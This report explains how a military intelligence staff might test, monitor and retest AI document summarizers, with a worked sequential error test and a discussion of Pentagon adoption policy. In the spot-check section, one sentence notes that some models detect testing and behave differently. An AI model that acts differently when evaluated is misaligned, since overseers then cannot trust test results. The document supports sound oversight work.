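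Delay has other drawbacks that don't appear in a test report. Unaided analysts keep making their own errors, and the staff in the running example spends 1,000 hours a month on work that might take 330 with the system. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, say the barriers that the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the department removed the old system without building a new one. In May 2026, it raised the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity for evaluation. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but, by their account, named no office to ensure it and provided no money for it. The acceleration strategy requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that such haste defeats its own purpose,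 because when nobody has identified how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then stop using it.

This last argument is plausible, though the evidence on automation bias suggests that some operators will trust the model too much. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which models hallucinated in 27% to 85% of short factual answers. The benchmark dates from 2025 and doesn't test summarizing documents in the prompt, so it isn't a good guide to how often an intelligence summarizer will be wrong.

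A 30-day deadline leaves time for only some tests. The staff can grade 200 drafts and estimate the average error rate within the month. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 rate of catastrophic errors takes about 550 hours of grading, or more than three full-time graders for the whole month. The seeding exercise that measured the reviewers' catch rate took three months. It would be reasonable to release a new model after 30 days for routine port summaries, with extra review until the staff knows the catch rate. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify relying on the model when deciding whether to send armed personnel onto a ship.

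Better testing tools could ease the conflict. In March 2026, the Pentagon and ODNI asked companies for a system to test new models on mission-specific tasks as vendors release them (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). The system would have to run automated attacks, simulate degraded networks, and compare how people and AI perform separately and together. Automated tests could run overnight, but the comparisons with people would still take weeks. NIST has announced a draft four-stage method for designing such assessments, open for comment until 6 October (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

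### Monitoring after release

Testing before release can't cover everything that users will do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST from a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, lists six things to monitor. For an intelligence summarizer, these could include the error rate (functionality), failed searches (operations), the time reviewers spend on each draft (human factors), planted false reports (security) and missing source descriptions (compliance). The sixth is the system's large-scale effect on people, which a single staff can hardly measure.

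Rao and colleagues found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but no settled view of how to do it, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. Organisations also often lack reliable correct answers to compare the outputs with, because these arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. An intelligence staff can at least check immediately whether a summary is faithful to its sources.

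Random spot checks are the most informative form of monitoring for such a staff. It could draw 50 of the month's 500 drafts at random and have graders mark them in full, which would take about nine hours. The draw has to include drafts that nobody complained about. Checking live work also helps because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. The graders should mark the drafts as they were before review, because the reviewers' corrections would hide a decline in the model.

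Incident reports help explain why errors occur. Anyone who finds a severe error should be able to report it in a few seconds, and the software should save the prompt, the retrieved passages and every later version of the text. Staff can then look for other summaries that used the same source and warn the people who received them. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the error rate. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that people have little incentive to report incidents and users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

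Secrecy makes monitoring harder. A vendor can't see what goes wrong on a closed network, so the user has to look for problems. One workshop participant asked how to monitor a system on such a network, and Rao and colleagues offer no general answer. The use of personal accounts also makes monitoring harder, because nobody can spot-check a summary written with a chatbot that the organisation doesn't know about.

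It isn't clear how many military projects plan to monitor their systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in the GAO audit, three of 10 officials didn't know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring. GAO's director for the review said these principles come from a memo, not a formal instruction. The projects ranged from target identification to surveillance processing, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. Even if the 10 were a random sample, the share of all projects whose officials don't know could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

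### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Suppose the staff regards severe errors in 2% of drafts as acceptable and 6% as unacceptable. If reviewers miss 20% of these errors, 0.4% of drafts would still contain one after review in the first case and 1.2% in the second. The limit in the assurance case is 1%. Grading about 240 drafts before counting the errors would take nearly five months at 50 drafts a month. A sequential test can detect an unacceptable rate earlier because the staff updates it after each graded draft.

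Abraham Wald, a mathematician, developed the method during the Second World War. After each graded draft, the test asks how much more probable the result would be at a 6% error rate than at a 2% rate. An error is three times as probable at 6%. A correct draft is slightly less probable, at 94% instead of 98%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of these ratios into addition, so the staff only has to keep a running total:

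$$\text{error: } \ln\frac{0.06}{0.02} \approx +1.10 \qquad\qquad \text{correct draft: } \ln\frac{0.94}{0.98} \approx -0.042$$

The limits depend on the risks the staff will accept. Here it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 2%, and a 5% chance of passing the system when the true rate is 6%. The limits are then

$$\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx \pm 2.94$$

If the total reaches +2.94, the staff concludes that the rate is closer to 6% and raises the alarm. If it reaches −2.94, the staff concludes that the rate is closer to 2% and starts a new test from zero. In this invented example, graders find five errors in 60 drafts:

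| Draft with an error | Errors so far | Correct drafts so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 1 | 11 | 0.64 |
| 30th | 2 | 28 | 1.02 |
| 41st | 3 | 38 | 1.70 |
| 52nd | 4 | 48 | 2.38 |
| 60th | 5 | 55 | 3.19 |

The test raises the alarm at the 60th draft. Three errors in the first 11 drafts would also have triggered it, whereas a system with no errors would pass after 71 drafts. On average, the test needs roughly 140 to 150 drafts if the true error rate is 2% and 100 to 120 if it is 6%. It takes longest at rates in between, averaging around 200 drafts at about 3.7%, where the system is almost equally likely to pass or fail.

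Even this faster test would typically take two months or more to detect a rise in the severe-error rate to 6% if staff graded 50 drafts a month. In that time the model would write at least 1,000 drafts, about 60 of them with a severe error. Grading 100 a month would halve the delay but double the work. False alarms should be tolerable, since staff would get one about every five years if the rate stayed at 2%.

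The test also assumes a constant error rate. If the model has done well for 60 drafts and then deteriorates, the total starts from about −2.5 and needs several extra errors to reach the upper limit. A common variant, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so a good early record can't offset later errors. CUSUM needs a higher upper limit to keep false alarms equally rare.

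An alarm shows that something has changed, which could be the model, the mix of requests, the quality of the sources or the graders' standards. The staff should have a response ready, such as returning routine summaries to analysts working without the model while they regrade some older drafts alongside the new ones. If the graders find more errors in the old drafts than they did the first time, their standards have probably changed.

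### Retesting after a change

A change to the model, the prompt or the sources can make the assurance case obsolete. After an update, JSP 936 requires teams to test both existing and new behaviours, because a model can lose an old ability while gaining a new one. Adding a source also calls for a retest, even if the model is the same, because a new feed of intercepts may push better passages out of the search results for unrelated requests.

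The models available to a unit can change quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil alongside Gemini on 31 August 2026. A unit that had tested its summaries with Gemini then had two more models to choose from, but no evidence of how well either performed. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI methods that are hard to assure. A staff could ask for advance notice of model changes in the same contract.

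Testers comparing two versions of a system should give both the same requests. Suppose that out of 200 requests, both versions make a severe error on three, only the old one on another three, and only the new one on another 10. The old version has failed six times and the new one 13 times. The three shared failures don't help choose between the versions, so the comparison depends on the 10-to-3 split. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

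The new version's severe-error rate was more than double the old version's in the sample, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, so a supplier might describe it as no evidence of a decline. Before the retest, the staff should decide how large a decline they would accept, then require evidence that the new version isn't worse than that. Otherwise, using a small test would favour every update, because the test could not detect the harm.

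Frequent updates also weaken monitoring. If the model changes every month and graders mark 50 drafts a month, the sequential test will seldom finish before the version being tested is replaced. Carrying the total over to the next version would mix evidence about two systems. To finish most tests within a month, graders would have to mark about 150 drafts, which takes 27 hours. A staff that can't spare the time could keep a tested version in service for six months and try newer versions in a separate pilot, even if the newer versions score better on benchmarks.
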